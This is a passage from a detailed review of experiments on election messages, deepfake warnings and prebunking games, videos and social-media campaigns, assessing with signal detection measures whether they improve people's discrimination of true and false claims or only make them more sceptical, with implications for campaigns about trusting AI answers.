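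The experiments compared two kinds of message with an unrelated placebo text. One quoted people who had accepted election results against their own political interest, such as Republican judges and officials in the United States and allies of Bolsonaro in Brazil. The other, a prebunk, warned people that they might see false claims about elections and then explained the security measures that protect the vote.

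The American experiment took place just before the 2022 midterm elections. In the placebo group, 71.8% said that Joe Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner in 2020, compared with 76.1% of those who read the Republican officials' statements and 75.4% of those who read the prebunk. Among Republicans, the shares were 32.5% with the placebo, 43.8% with the officials' statements and 38.5% with the prebunk.

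In Brazil, 56.6% of the placebo group were confident in the 2022 election result, compared with 64.2% of those given the quotations from Bolsonaro's allies and 63.4% of those given the prebunk. Among the third of participants who felt most warmly towards Bolsonaro, confidence rose from 20.0% to about 28% with either message. The prebunk also did more than the quotations to help Brazilians recognise true statements about election procedures and reject false ones.

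Belief rose for true statements and fell for false ones, an effect that the warnings about misinformation mostly didn't have. A likely reason is that the messages contained facts close to the statements on which Carey and colleagues later tested people. The experiment therefore shows that people learned those facts, but not that they would judge a new rumour about elections any better.

Another American experiment, in January 2023, tested the prebunk with and without its opening warning that people might try to mislead readers. Belief in false statements about elections fell from 19.5% in the placebo group to 12.3% with the warning and 10.6% without it. Among Republicans, it fell from 41.3% to 24.4% and 19.7%, respectively.

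The effects on confidence and on beliefs about the extent of fraud were smaller. The facts had a significant effect on five of six such measures without the warning and on none with it. Carey and colleagues conclude that the facts, not the warning, produced the effects. That seems right, and the warning added nothing at best. The evidence that it was harmful is weaker, because a direct comparison of the two versions showed a difference on only one of the six measures.

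Some of the effects lasted longer than a week. Carey and colleagues surveyed the first American group again in December 2022 and January 2023. The effects of the quotations were mostly no longer detectable, but in December people who had read the prebunk still believed in less fraud than the placebo group did. About a quarter of the participants had dropped out by December, and nearly half by January, at similar rates in each group.

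The elections these messages described were sound, so greater confidence was an improvement for almost everyone who had doubts. A campaign about AI would lack this advantage because AI answers are reliable on some subjects and not on others. A message that raised confidence in all of them would increase trust in unreliable answers, just as a general warning reduces trust in reliable ones. The method of giving people specific facts might still carry over, for example by telling them which kinds of question a system answers well and how anyone knows.

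### Warnings that AI-made videos exist

The closest parallel to "AI can make mistakes" in this research is a warning that some videos are deepfakes, which show people doing or saying things they never did or said. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, hired an actor to play a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine, then made a deepfake version by swapping the actor's face. About 1,400 Americans watched either the real video or the deepfake, and half of each group saw a notice above the video that computers can now convincingly manipulate videos of people.

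Participants then rated how far they agreed that the video was a deepfake, on a scale from −3 to 3. The notice raised the average rating by 0.5 points among people who watched the deepfake and by 0.73 among those who watched the real video. The two increases did not differ significantly, so the notice made people more suspicious of both videos without helping them tell the two apart.

The same researchers ran another experiment using a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants knew that Romney was a Republican. The warning notice raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. When later asked whether Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion, people who had seen the notice were 14.1 percentage points less likely to correctly say yes.

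The notice could not have improved detection in the first experiment, because people who saw no notice could not tell the deepfake from the real video either. If an item contains no clue that viewers can use, making them more careful can only change how much they doubt it. AI answers often contain no usable clue for people who don't know the subject.

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested a general and a specific warning about deepfakes. They filmed an actor playing a local official who admits taking a bribe, and made a deepfake with the same script. Before the video, some participants read "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos", some read that this particular video was a deepfake, and others read no warning.

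The general warning had no detectable effect on whether people thought the video was fake, but it made them rely on the video less. The share who judged the official guilty because of the video fell from 87% to 63% for the deepfake and from 90% to 82% for the real recording. If these shares are treated as acceptance rates, d′ rises from about 0.16 to about 0.60, which would mean that the warning improved discrimination between the deepfake and the real recording. Many participants mentioned visible defects in the deepfake, so the warning could plausibly have led people to act on what they saw.

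But each of these groups had only 37 to 40 people, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Clark and Lewandowsky found no significant difference between the warnings' effects on the deepfake and on the real video. They advise against general deepfake warnings, and the larger experiments by Ternovski and colleagues support that advice better than this one does.

A warning about the particular video was more effective, but about 47% of those who watched the deepfake after reading that it was fake still judged the official guilty because of what he said in it. When the same warning wrongly preceded the real recording, that share fell from 90% to 66%. Specific warnings therefore help only to the extent that they are accurate, and false alarms lead some people to reject good evidence.

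Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, repeated the test of specific warnings with 1,250 people in Britain. In their video, a supposed witness accuses a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning that the video was probably fake reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but warned viewers still thought the politician more likely to be guilty than people who had not seen the video did. The experiment used no real videos, so it did not test how such warnings affect belief in them. Spearing and colleagues' review of earlier work found that general warnings do little or nothing to help people detect deepfakes and often reduce trust in all content.

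Several governments want platforms to label AI-made content, and the European Union's AI Act requires labels for deepfakes. Clark and Lewandowsky cite research in which "AI-generated" labels reduced belief in the labelled posts but had little effect on how likely people said they were to engage with them. Because these labels don't indicate whether a post is true, labelling an accurate AI-made chart could lower belief in a correct figure.

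### Teaching people what to look for

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) describes earlier tips that helped people spot AI-made images but also made them doubt real ones. Lessons that describe the signs of a fake should still do better than general warnings if those warnings fail because they give people nothing to use.

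One experiment tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans. The first described common errors in AI-made images, such as inconsistent lighting or impossible anatomy, and the second added example pictures. The third was a game in which people looked for the errors. In the fourth, people classified images and were told whether they were right. The fifth explained how AI generates images. Afterwards, participants judged 15 images as real or fake, and two weeks later they judged a different set.

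The lessons improved the detection of fake images by up to 13 percentage points, and people continued to trust real ones. This is the best evidence in this group of experiments that a few minutes of teaching can help people tell real images from fake ones without making them sceptical of both.

The gain depends on fakes still containing the errors described. Geissler and colleagues note that deepfake-detection software soon goes out of date as the methods of making fakes change, and a list of visual clues is likely to as well. Someone who has learned to look for strange hands may then trust a fake with perfect hands more than before. A lesson on AI advice would be even harder to keep useful, because chatbots' mistakes are rarely visible in the text and the subjects they get wrong change with each new model.

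### What one-shot online surveys can show

Random assignment makes these experiments good at comparing messages. Before printing a poster about AI, a health service could test a draft this way in a week or two, at modest cost, to see whether it makes people less likely to accept correct answers from AI.

The size of an effect in a survey is a poor guide to its size in a population. Real campaigns may have weaker effects because most people ignore most public advertising. But campaigns also repeat their message for months, and news reports add to it. Ternovski and colleagues point out that larger doses could produce more scepticism than their single notice did.

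Pfänder and Altay say that asking people to rate accuracy draws their attention to it, so they may judge news better in an experiment than when they are scrolling through a feed. Participants in these experiments also faced no consequences for their mistakes, such as losing money by believing a false claim or missing a useful treatment by rejecting a true one.

The choice of test statements matters as much as the choice of message. Hoes and colleagues made up their false statements so that participants could not have seen them before, and measured each person's beliefs with only five statements. Five ratings are enough to compare large groups but give very little information about one person's ability to judge. A message might also help with obvious falsehoods but not subtle ones, and an experiment with only one kind would miss the difference.

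People outside experiments also have some control over what they see. Pfänder and Altay suggest that people may protect themselves from false news mainly by avoiding sources with a bad reputation, not by examining each story. Experiments remove that option because the researchers choose every item. People similarly decide which questions to ask a chatbot and which to take to a doctor or an official website. A campaign could change those decisions without making anyone better at judging individual answers, and a survey with a fixed set of items would not detect the change.

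## The disputed reanalyses of prebunking experiments

Prebunking, or psychological inoculation, tries to teach people what to look for, which a warning to be careful does not do. People learn how a manipulation technique works and see a weakened example with a rebuttal before they encounter the real thing. Supporters and critics have both applied signal detection theory to prebunking experiments, many of which were run by the same researchers, and they disagree about whether prebunking improves discrimination or only raises the response threshold.

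### How prebunking works

Prebunking goes back to the psychologist William McGuire, who compared persuasion to infection in the early 1960s. A vaccine contains a virus too weak to cause illness but strong enough to make the body produce antibodies. McGuire thought that people who see a weak argument against something they believe, along with its refutation, will resist stronger arguments later.

A prebunk usually warns readers that somebody may try to mislead them, then presents a weakened version of the misleading claim or technique and explains what is wrong with it. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes a study in which participants read that some political actors try to mislead people about climate change, then read facts and arguments against the false claims before seeing those claims at full strength. Some prebunks also let people practise.

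The election prebunk that Carey and colleagues tested gave people facts about particular elections, which are little use against rumours on other subjects. Many newer prebunks instead teach people to recognise misleading techniques, such as quoting fake experts, because the same technique appears in many false claims.

In the browser game Bad News, players act as producers of fake news, trying to gain followers without losing credibility. In about 15 minutes, they learn six techniques: impersonation, emotional language, polarisation, conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. Go Viral!, a five-minute game about COVID-19, covers fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories. Players of both games spend their time making misinformation rather than sorting it from sound reports.

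Prebunking videos last 30 to 90 seconds and each explain one technique. Viewers only watch, so they may take in less than people who play a prebunking game. But a game works only on people willing to finish it, whereas a campaign can show a video to millions as an advertisement.

### What the early studies left out

Many early prebunking studies measured only whether people believed less misinformation afterwards. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled 42 studies with 42,530 participants. Of these, 31 reported how credible people found misinformation, but only 12 reported how well people told it from real information. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a meta-analysis covering 85,373 people, assessed only belief in misleading content and willingness to share it, which cannot show whether people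 also became more sceptical of accurate information.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed data from the five papers they found with usable ratings of both true and false news, four on the game Bad News and one on Go Viral!. In some of these papers, the original researchers had collected ratings of true news but left them out of their main analysis.

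For discrimination, they calculated each participant's AUC. For the threshold, they used a measure called B″D, which avoids the assumption that the evidence follows two normal curves. With H as the share of true items that people accept and F as the share of false ones:

B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]

The measure runs from −1 for someone who accepts everything to 1 for someone who rejects everything. In the invented poster campaign described earlier, it would rise from −0.86 to −0.53. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated it at each point of the rating scale above the lowest and averaged the results.

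Four of the experiments randomly assigned people to play one of the games or Tetris. The table shows how much each measure changed from the test before playing to the average of the tests afterwards.

| Experiment | People (game / Tetris) | Change in AUC, game | Change in AUC, Tetris | Change in B″D, game | Change in B″D, Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, tested once afterwards | 96 / 102 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.17 | +0.04 |
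| Bad News, followed for 13 weeks | 58 / 60 | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.30 | +0.07 |
| Bad News, followed for 9 weeks | 54 / 56 | +0.03 | 0.00 | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Go Viral!, followed for a week | 151 / 235 | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.16 | +0.03 |

In all four experiments, the game made people clearly stricter than Tetris did. Discrimination hardly changed, although the small differences all favour the game.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham then pooled all eight groups that had played a fake-news game and all five control groups. Discrimination improved by 0.17 standard deviations in the game groups and 0.09 in the control groups, a difference of 0.08 (p = 0.606). Strictness rose by 0.57 standard deviations in the game groups and 0.16 in the control groups, a difference of 0.41 (p = 0.012). They concluded that the games don't improve discrimination and might do harm by increasing distrust of legitimate news.

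The evidence for stricter thresholds is strong, but the evidence that discrimination stayed the same is weaker. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference in discrimination of about −0.2 to 0.4, so the games could have produced a modest improvement that the analysis was too small to detect. The pooled data came from 17,867 people, but only 812 of them took part in the four randomised experiments above. Most of the rest answered a voluntary survey inside one of the games, with no control group.

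The stricter thresholds persisted throughout the experiment that tested people four times over 13 weeks. In the experiment that tested people immediately and again after nine weeks, the thresholds had loosened by the second test.

### The larger analysis

Two years later, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and reached the opposite conclusion. They report that both games and videos helped participants tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical or more credulous overall. They recommend prebunking as safe to use on a large scale.

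In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford describes a study's main graph. The ROC curve for people who had received a prebunk bows further towards the top left corner than the control groups' curve along its whole length, which indicates better discrimination.

The main argument for trusting this result over the earlier one is that it uses more data. An improvement too small to show up in a few experiments with 50 to 150 people per group can become clear across 33 experiments. The data and code are also open, and Simchon and colleagues registered their analysis in advance.

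Stafford's main doubt is that all 33 experiments came from one extended research group, so adding more of them does not remove any flaw they share. For example, if the false items in the tests contained clear but unrealistic signs of manipulation, people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging the misinformation they normally meet. He argues that 33 similar experiments should not count 33 times as much as one contrary result from another laboratory. Even so, the new analysis made him more inclined to think prebunking works.

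He treats the experiment by Hoes and colleagues as an independent result against prebunking, but it tested fact-checks, tips and news reports, not prebunks. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham mention a better independent test from their own work. When they used a larger set of true and false items that had circulated online, Bad News changed neither discrimination nor the threshold. This fits Stafford's suspicion about artificial test items, though it is one study of one game.

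### The network meta-analysis

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint, is a network meta-analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. This method compares several treatments at once, including some that no experiment tested directly against each other. Media-literacy training and inoculation both made people stricter about what they judged to be true, but neither improved discrimination, the ability to tell true information from false. Accuracy prompts, which ask people to consider whether something is true, had no significant effect on strictness or discrimination. Paying people for correct answers improved discrimination without changing how strict they were.

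This seems to support the critics, but very little of the data concerned prebunking. According to the supplement, the main analysis included 5,015 people who had received media-literacy training and only 729 who had received inoculation. An extended analysis raised the inoculation group to 2,711, still a small fraction of the participants in Simchon and colleagues' 33 experiments. The preprint is therefore much better evidence about media-literacy training than about prebunking.

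The effect of payment suggests that some people can judge news better than they usually do but don't make the effort. If so, teaching them about manipulation techniques addresses the wrong problem. A campaign cannot pay everybody to think harder, but it could remind people when a mistake would have serious consequences.

### Why the analyses disagree

Differences between laboratories cannot explain why Modirrousta-Galian and Higham disagree with Simchon and colleagues, because both sides relied on data from the same research group. Sander van der Linden, a Cambridge psychologist and leading advocate of prebunking, is an author of all five papers that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed and of the larger meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues. The larger analysis added many more experiments, included videos, and used a different statistical model.

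The choice of test items probably matters more. The largest dataset in the critical reanalysis came from 13,564 players of Bad News, whose AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91. The two true items they rated were that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Britain would leave the European Union in 2019. Before the game, players gave these an average of 6.10 out of 7, compared with 2.61 for the false items, which were about obscure matters such as a delay to a television series.

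Hardly anyone would start to doubt a true item about Brexit after playing a game, so a general increase in suspicion could lower only the ratings of false items, which would look like better discrimination. In another experiment, the true items were as obscure as the false ones (one was about television ratings for the Super Bowl), and players became more suspicious of both. If many of the 33 pooled experiments used obvious true items, some of the improvement that Simchon and colleagues found could have come from general suspicion.

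The number of true items also matters. With two true and three false items, a person's AUC depends on only six comparisons. Some of the experiments used 18 false items and only three true ones. Participants may have noticed that nearly everything was false and sensibly become stricter, as people do when a signal is rare. But Tetris players in those experiments saw the same mix of items and changed much less. Go Viral! players became stricter even in experiments with equal numbers of true and false items.

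Judging whether something is manipulative also differs from judging whether it is true. Newspapers use frightening or polarising language in accurate reports, so someone who has learned to notice such language may rate those reports lower too. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham suggest that the games may have made people stricter partly because players learned the techniques properly and then found them in true news.

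Supporters of prebunking have a good reason to care about manipulation as well as falsehood. Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Tune in to the prebunking network!*, cite a 2021 newspaper headline, "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine", which misled people by suggesting that the vaccine caused the death. They also cite research estimating that such headlines reduced people's willingness to be vaccinated 46 times as much as outright falsehoods did. Learning to question that headline would be useful even if it did not improve a person's score on a test of true and false statements.

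Finally, the statistical methods treat the ratings differently. The critics used every point on each rating scale but calculated AUC separately for each person, which gives noisy scores when there are few items. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which copes better with noisy scores because it estimates individuals, experiments and the overall effect together. In the network meta-analysis, the researchers reduced each scale to "true" or "false" and excluded people who had chosen the midpoint. Overall, 27.68% of participants were excluded. People who choose the midpoint may be the least certain, and a warning probably affects them most.

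A more neutral analysis may eventually help. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024) sets out a plan by Pfänder and Altay to calculate d′ and c in the same way for experiments from many laboratories. Their June 2025 slides, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, include data from 13 experiments, none of which tested a prebunking game or video. They said it was not yet clear whether interventions sharpen judgement or only make people more sceptical.

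### Which designs sharpen judgement

The technique a prebunk teaches seems to affect the result. Biddlestone and colleagues tested six videos in two experiments with 1,583 and 1,603 participants. In the first, people in Britain watched a video on polarisation, conspiracy theories or fake experts, or an unrelated one about freezer burn. The videos in the second covered whataboutism (answering a criticism by accusing someone else), moving the goalposts (demanding new evidence once the old demand has been met) and the strawman (attacking a distorted version of an opponent's argument). Participants then rated how manipulative social media posts were.

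All six videos made people better at spotting posts that used the technique. Only the videos on polarisation and the strawman improved discernment, defined here as the gap between ratings of manipulative and sound posts. The video on moving the goalposts seemed to make people distrust relevant posts in general, including sound ones.

The remaining three videos raised detection without significantly changing ratings of sound posts, but they did not significantly improve discernment. They probably made people slightly more suspicious of sound posts, an effect too small to be significant itself but large enough to make the gain in discernment non-significant. The six videos came from the same team and had a similar format, so a campaign cannot assume that a new video will work because an earlier one did. A rise in detection does not show that a video worked, since even the video that spread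 distrust raised detection.

A prebunk that teaches people to recognise a manipulation technique may not help them judge what is true. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 7,286 people in which a prebunk on emotional manipulation helped them identify the technique but not tell true from false information. They became better at judging truth only when the researchers added an accuracy prompt.

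A large climate study supports the same conclusion. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023) gave 6,816 people one of six short texts or none. The texts covered subjects such as the scientific consensus, the trustworthiness of climate scientists and the pleasures of climate-friendly living. One encouraged people to consider how accurate a claim was. All except a control group then read 20 real posts containing climate disinformation.

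The posts reduced belief in climate change and made people feel less positive about climate action. The texts gave almost no protection, and any effect on these outcomes was smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. Five of the six texts seemed to protect people's feelings about climate action against the first post, but this protection faded as more posts followed. When participants later sorted true and false climate statements, only those who had read the accuracy text did significantly better than people who had read the posts without any preparation, getting 0.36 more answers right on average (95% interval 0.15 to 0.57).

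None of the six texts taught people to recognise a manipulation technique, so the study provides little evidence about games or videos that do. It suggests that the effect of a short text does not survive a long run of disinformation, which people with a strong interest in a subject may well encounter. The accuracy text's success is a little surprising, because accuracy prompts alone had no significant effect in the network meta-analysis. They may work better when they mention the subject people are about to judge.

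The most promising recent design adds practice and a warning against excessive suspicion. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. They turned the results into a briefing on 13 groups of strategies and how often each appears. After reading it, people practised finding the strategies in three claims and received feedback. The full version also reminded them that a persuasion strategy does not prove a claim false.

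In a preregistered experiment, 749 American adults received the full briefing, part of it, an accuracy prompt or nothing. Each rated 20 claims, seven true and 13 false, on a seven-point scale. The full briefing widened the average gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). It raised AUC, a secondary measure, from 76% to 80%, which was just significant (p = 0.047).

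The gains came mostly on unfamiliar claims, where the gap widened by 0.42 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80), compared with 0.04 on familiar ones. Average belief in true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 in every group. If that result holds elsewhere, the briefing, unlike a general warning, would do no harm even where nearly all claims are true.

There are several reasons for caution. The main comparison showed no significant effect. People rated their familiarity with the claims only after the briefing, which might have influenced the ratings. Only 85% of people in the groups that learned about strategies finished, against 92% in the other groups, so those who stayed may have been unusually motivated. All the false claims were written by AI. Participants who received the full briefing mentioned a taught strategy in only 4.1% of their explanations for false claims, compared with 1.3% for participants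 who received no briefing. Either they used the lesson without mentioning it, or most of them did not use it much.

Guo and colleagues also ran the test on language models acting as survey participants. With one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the briefing without the reminder lowered belief in true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 and did not lower belief in false ones. Adding the reminder raised belief in true claims and lowered it in false ones. The researchers did not detect the same harm in people, so the reminder may matter less for them, but it adds only one sentence to the briefing.

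The effect of practice with feedback is hard to separate from that of the lesson. In the network meta-analysis, feedback alone had no significant effect, but only 57 people had received it, and the playbook experiment always combined feedback with the lesson. There is still a good reason to include feedback, because it can show people who practise on both true and false examples when they have become too suspicious. Bad News and Go Viral! don't give players this correction.

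Current evidence suggests that prebunks can improve people's ability to spot a technique they have just learned, though probably only slightly. Prebunks are most likely to help people judge what is true when the technique is rare in reliable material and people are also told to consider accuracy. Games and videos that mainly teach people how others may deceive them can instead make people more reluctant to accept claims as true, especially unfamiliar true ones. Neither side has shown much about how prebunks affect people months after they come across one by chance.

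Prebunks about manipulation would do little for the charity founder with the wrong incorporation fee, because a chatbot's mistaken £13 contains no strawman, scapegoat or appeal to fear. A prebunk for AI advice would have to demonstrate the error itself, for instance by showing an invented court case and the search that exposes it. It would also need to show a real case that the same search confirms, so that people learn when to accept an answer as well as when to reject one.

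## Field trials of mass campaigns

Most people in the experiments described so far had agreed to take a survey. A public campaign has to work on people who are scrolling past or waiting for a different video to start. Researchers have tested this by running prebunking videos as paid advertisements on social media, usually with money or staff from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. These trials tell us more about reach and cost than about viewers' judgement, mostly because the platforms let advertisers ask each user only one question.

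### One question on YouTube

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, ran two 90-second prebunks as advertisements before YouTube videos. One covered emotional language and the other false dichotomies, which present two options as if there were no others. The campaign targeted American adults who had recently watched political or news videos. Over 15 days, YouTube showed the advertisements to about 5.4 million people, and 967,347 of them (18%) watched for at least 30 seconds. These views cost about five cents each, roughly $48,000 in all.

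Within a day, YouTube asked a random 30% of those viewers one voluntary question, and about 4% of those asked answered. They saw a made-up headline and chose which manipulation technique it contained, if any, from four options. The 11,432 viewers who answered were right about five percentage points more often than 11,200 similar users who had not seen the videos. The effect was 0.09 on a standard scale, below the 0.10 that the researchers had set before the trial as the smallest effect they would care about.

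On these figures, the campaign paid about a dollar for each extra viewer who could name the technique a day later. That is cheap, but the five-point gain applies only to people who chose not to skip the advertisement. Averaged over everyone who was offered it, the gain is about one point.

All six headlines in the YouTube test contained a manipulation technique. Roozenbeek and colleagues had also used neutral posts in their laboratory experiments with the same videos, and viewers became better at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones. The researchers left neutral items out of the YouTube test because each question cost money. One of the headlines was "What this airline did for its passengers will make you tear up". The right answer was "emotional language", although the story could easily be true, and the video made no difference to how people answered it.

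### What people shared on X

YouTube does not publish data on what its users go on to watch, so the trial could not show whether anyone behaved differently afterwards. Posts on X, formerly Twitter, were easier to study. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered studies there, from September 2021 and September 2022. The researchers listed 967,640 accounts that followed people whose posts had been flagged as misinformation. They paid X $15,562.72 to show half of the accounts a 30-second prebunk on emotional manipulation and the other half a video about children's learning.

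For privacy reasons, X's advertising system targeted only about 30% of the accounts on the list and filled the rest of the audience with other users. Only about a quarter of the targeted accounts saw a video, so at most about 7.5% of the listed accounts saw one, and the researchers could not tell which. If the video had made its viewers share 10% less unreliable news, average sharing of such news across the list would have fallen by only 0.75%.

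Neither study found a meaningful change. In the first, about 0.47% of posts with links led to unreliable news sites in both groups. In the second, the prebunk did not reduce the amount of angry, fearful or sad material people posted or retweeted. A follow-up survey was meant to test people's judgement of both manipulative and neutral posts, but it produced only 68 usable answers, compared with about 1,000 in each laboratory experiment.

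The paper is most useful for showing how easily such data can make a campaign falsely appear to work. Roozenbeek and colleagues compared the change in each group's retweets from before the campaign to after it, using time windows of different lengths. Over the whole period, most of the emotions they measured differed significantly between the groups. The video is very unlikely to have caused this, because an earlier experiment had found that its effect disappeared within 48 hours. With 24 hours on either side of the launch, some differences were still significant, but they followed no sensible pattern and did not include anger, fear or disgust, the emotions mentioned in the video. With one hour on either side, almost nothing was significant. A second statistical method suggested that the video had slightly increased angry and sad retweets, the opposite of what the first method showed.

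Someone who checked all these windows and reported only one could have claimed either that the campaign worked or that it backfired. The researchers point out that some earlier studies of online behaviour did not fix their windows in advance. Anyone evaluating a campaign about AI from usage data, such as clicks on the sources under a chatbot's answers, would face the same temptation.

Roozenbeek and colleagues attribute their result to a lack of exposure and do not take it as proof that the video has no effect on sharing. That is fair, but they also explain why any effect would probably be small. The video can change what someone shares only if that person watches it, would otherwise have shared something misleading by mistake, and meets the misleading item before forgetting the lesson. Similarly, a campaign about AI prevents a mistake only when someone has noticed the message, remembers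 it when they next consult a chatbot, gets a wrong answer, and would otherwise have accepted that answer.

They also discuss an earlier trial by another team that did find a clear change in behaviour. People who took a quiz on spotting internet trolls retweeted less of everything during the following week. The quiz may have made them less sure of online content in general. If so, it changed their behaviour in the way a stricter response threshold would.

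### Instagram, and a gap that did not fade

The largest gain in any of these trials came from an Instagram campaign described in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026). In February 2025, the campaign showed a 19-second advertisement to 375,597 people in Britain aged 18 to 34. The advertisement warned them about emotional manipulation, using the made-up headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". The campaign cost a little over $7,000, or $8.25 per thousand showings. About 12% of the people reached watched at least half of the video, at roughly 16 cents each.

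One to ten days later, Instagram showed a poll to these viewers and to a control group. The poll asked whether a headline was an example of fearmongering or of a false dilemma. Of 403 viewers, 59.6% chose the correct answer, fearmongering, compared with 38.2% of 403 people in the control group.

This result cannot show calibration, because the poll's only headline was manipulative. An advertisement that made people 21 points more likely to call any headline fearmongering, including a sober report of a real danger, would have produced the same result. The poll therefore gives no estimate of discrimination or of the response threshold. It also did not offer "neither" as an answer, and the advertisement had taught viewers about only one of the two options, so they could answer correctly just by remembering its subject.

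The comparison between the groups has problems too. Instagram does not allow advertisers to assign users at random, so van der Linden and colleagues put people born in April, July and October in the control group. Birth month is a reasonable substitute for random assignment. But they then polled only the people in the other group who had watched at least half of the video, and applied no such filter to the controls. People who watch that much of an advertisement about manipulation are probably more interested in the subject than those who skip it. In both groups, people answered the poll fewer than 1% of the times it was shown, and the response rate was more than twice as high among viewers as among controls.

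Five months later, the researchers repeated the poll, probably with different people from the same groups. Of 244 viewers, 66.4% chose fearmongering, compared with 44.0% of 432 controls, so the gap was still 22 points. The researchers take this as a sign that the lesson lasted, and suggest that a message about a single technique is easier to remember.

The stability of the gap is puzzling, because laboratory studies of prebunking usually find that the effect shrinks. In one experiment, the video used on X lost its effect within two days. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises more favourable research, in which viewers still did better than a control group after 30 days, but the sharpest drop came in the first days. If 19 seconds of teaching had produced the whole gap on Instagram, some of it should have disappeared by July. A difference between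 the kinds of people in the two groups would not have faded, so self-selection probably explains a good part of the 21 points. Even if the advertisement caused the whole gap, the average gain across everyone it reached would be about 2.6 points.

Jigsaw paid for the study and the campaign, and two of the five researchers had received research funding from it. The other three work for Reality Team, the American organisation that helped design the advertisement. The paper discloses all of this and acknowledges most of the weaknesses above. Still, because the people running the trial had so many choices to make, it would be more convincing if somebody without a stake in the method repeated it.

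### The 2024 European election campaign

In *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe*, Moonshot, a company that works against online harms, describes what it calls the largest prebunking campaign to date. Moonshot ran it with Google and Jigsaw around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. Three animated videos featuring a detective explained scapegoating, taking information out of context, and discrediting people with personal attacks. The campaign advertised on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram to people aged 45 and over in France, Germany, Italy, Belgium and Poland.

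Moonshot reports a reach of more than 120 million people. Its figures for the individual videos add up to about 124 million, including a smaller later campaign in Hungary, so the total may count the same person up to three times. The campaigns could have reached as few as about 41 million different people.

Within 48 hours of showing a video, YouTube asked a random sample of viewers one question about the technique, as in the American trial. Among 304,565 respondents, viewers answered correctly 1.53 percentage points more often than controls. The discrediting video had no effect in Germany or Poland, and the scapegoating video had none in Poland. Moonshot multiplied the gains by the number of people reached and concluded that about 1.5 million viewers had become better at recognising the techniques.

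The gain is less than a third of that in the American trial. It is hard to say why, because the campaign was much larger, its audience was older and the videos were different. The live surveys again covered only manipulation techniques, so they cannot show whether the videos made people suspicious of ordinary posts.

In follow-up surveys in September and October 2024, Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues randomly assigned 19,735 people aged 45 and over to watch either one of the inoculation videos or highlights of Lionel Messi's football career (*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, 2026). Some people in France, Germany and Italy saw 20-second versions. Participants then judged a mix of manipulative and neutral posts on the same subjects. For example, the manipulative post about shopping addiction blamed teenagers' online shopping for the failure of local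 businesses, while the neutral one gave the share of Americans with the addiction.

Participants rated how manipulative each post was on a seven-point scale and picked the technique it used from a list that ended with "None of the above", the right answer for neutral posts. The table shows the effects of the 50-second videos compared with the football video, in standard deviations.

| Video | Manipulative posts: rating | Neutral posts: rating | Manipulative posts: right technique | Neutral posts: "None of the above" |
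|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scapegoating | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.36 | −0.20 |
| Out of context | +0.11 | −0.01 | +0.32 | −0.19 |
| Discrediting | +0.13 | −0.03 | +0.21 | −0.13 |

The ratings are encouraging. After watching the videos, people rated manipulative posts as slightly more manipulative, but none of the six videos, long or short, significantly changed their ratings of neutral posts. A general rise in suspicion should have raised the ratings of both.

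On the second measure, people did worse after each of the six videos, because they were less likely to recognise that a neutral post used no technique. The supplement to *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* gives the shares for posts about discrediting. After the football video, people named the technique in 52% of manipulative posts and correctly chose "None of the above" for 65% of neutral ones. After the long discrediting video, the shares were 60% and 56%. If naming a technique counts as raising the alarm, d′ went from about 0.43 to 0.40, so almost the whole effect was that people became readier to find something wrong. These shares are only a rough guide, because the standard deviations reported with the neutral posts are larger than is possible for shares.

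The paper nevertheless reports that all six videos improved "technique discernment". This score is the share of right answers on manipulative posts minus the share on neutral posts, so mistakes on neutral posts raise it. A perfect judge would score zero, and someone who found the expected technique in every post would get the highest possible score.

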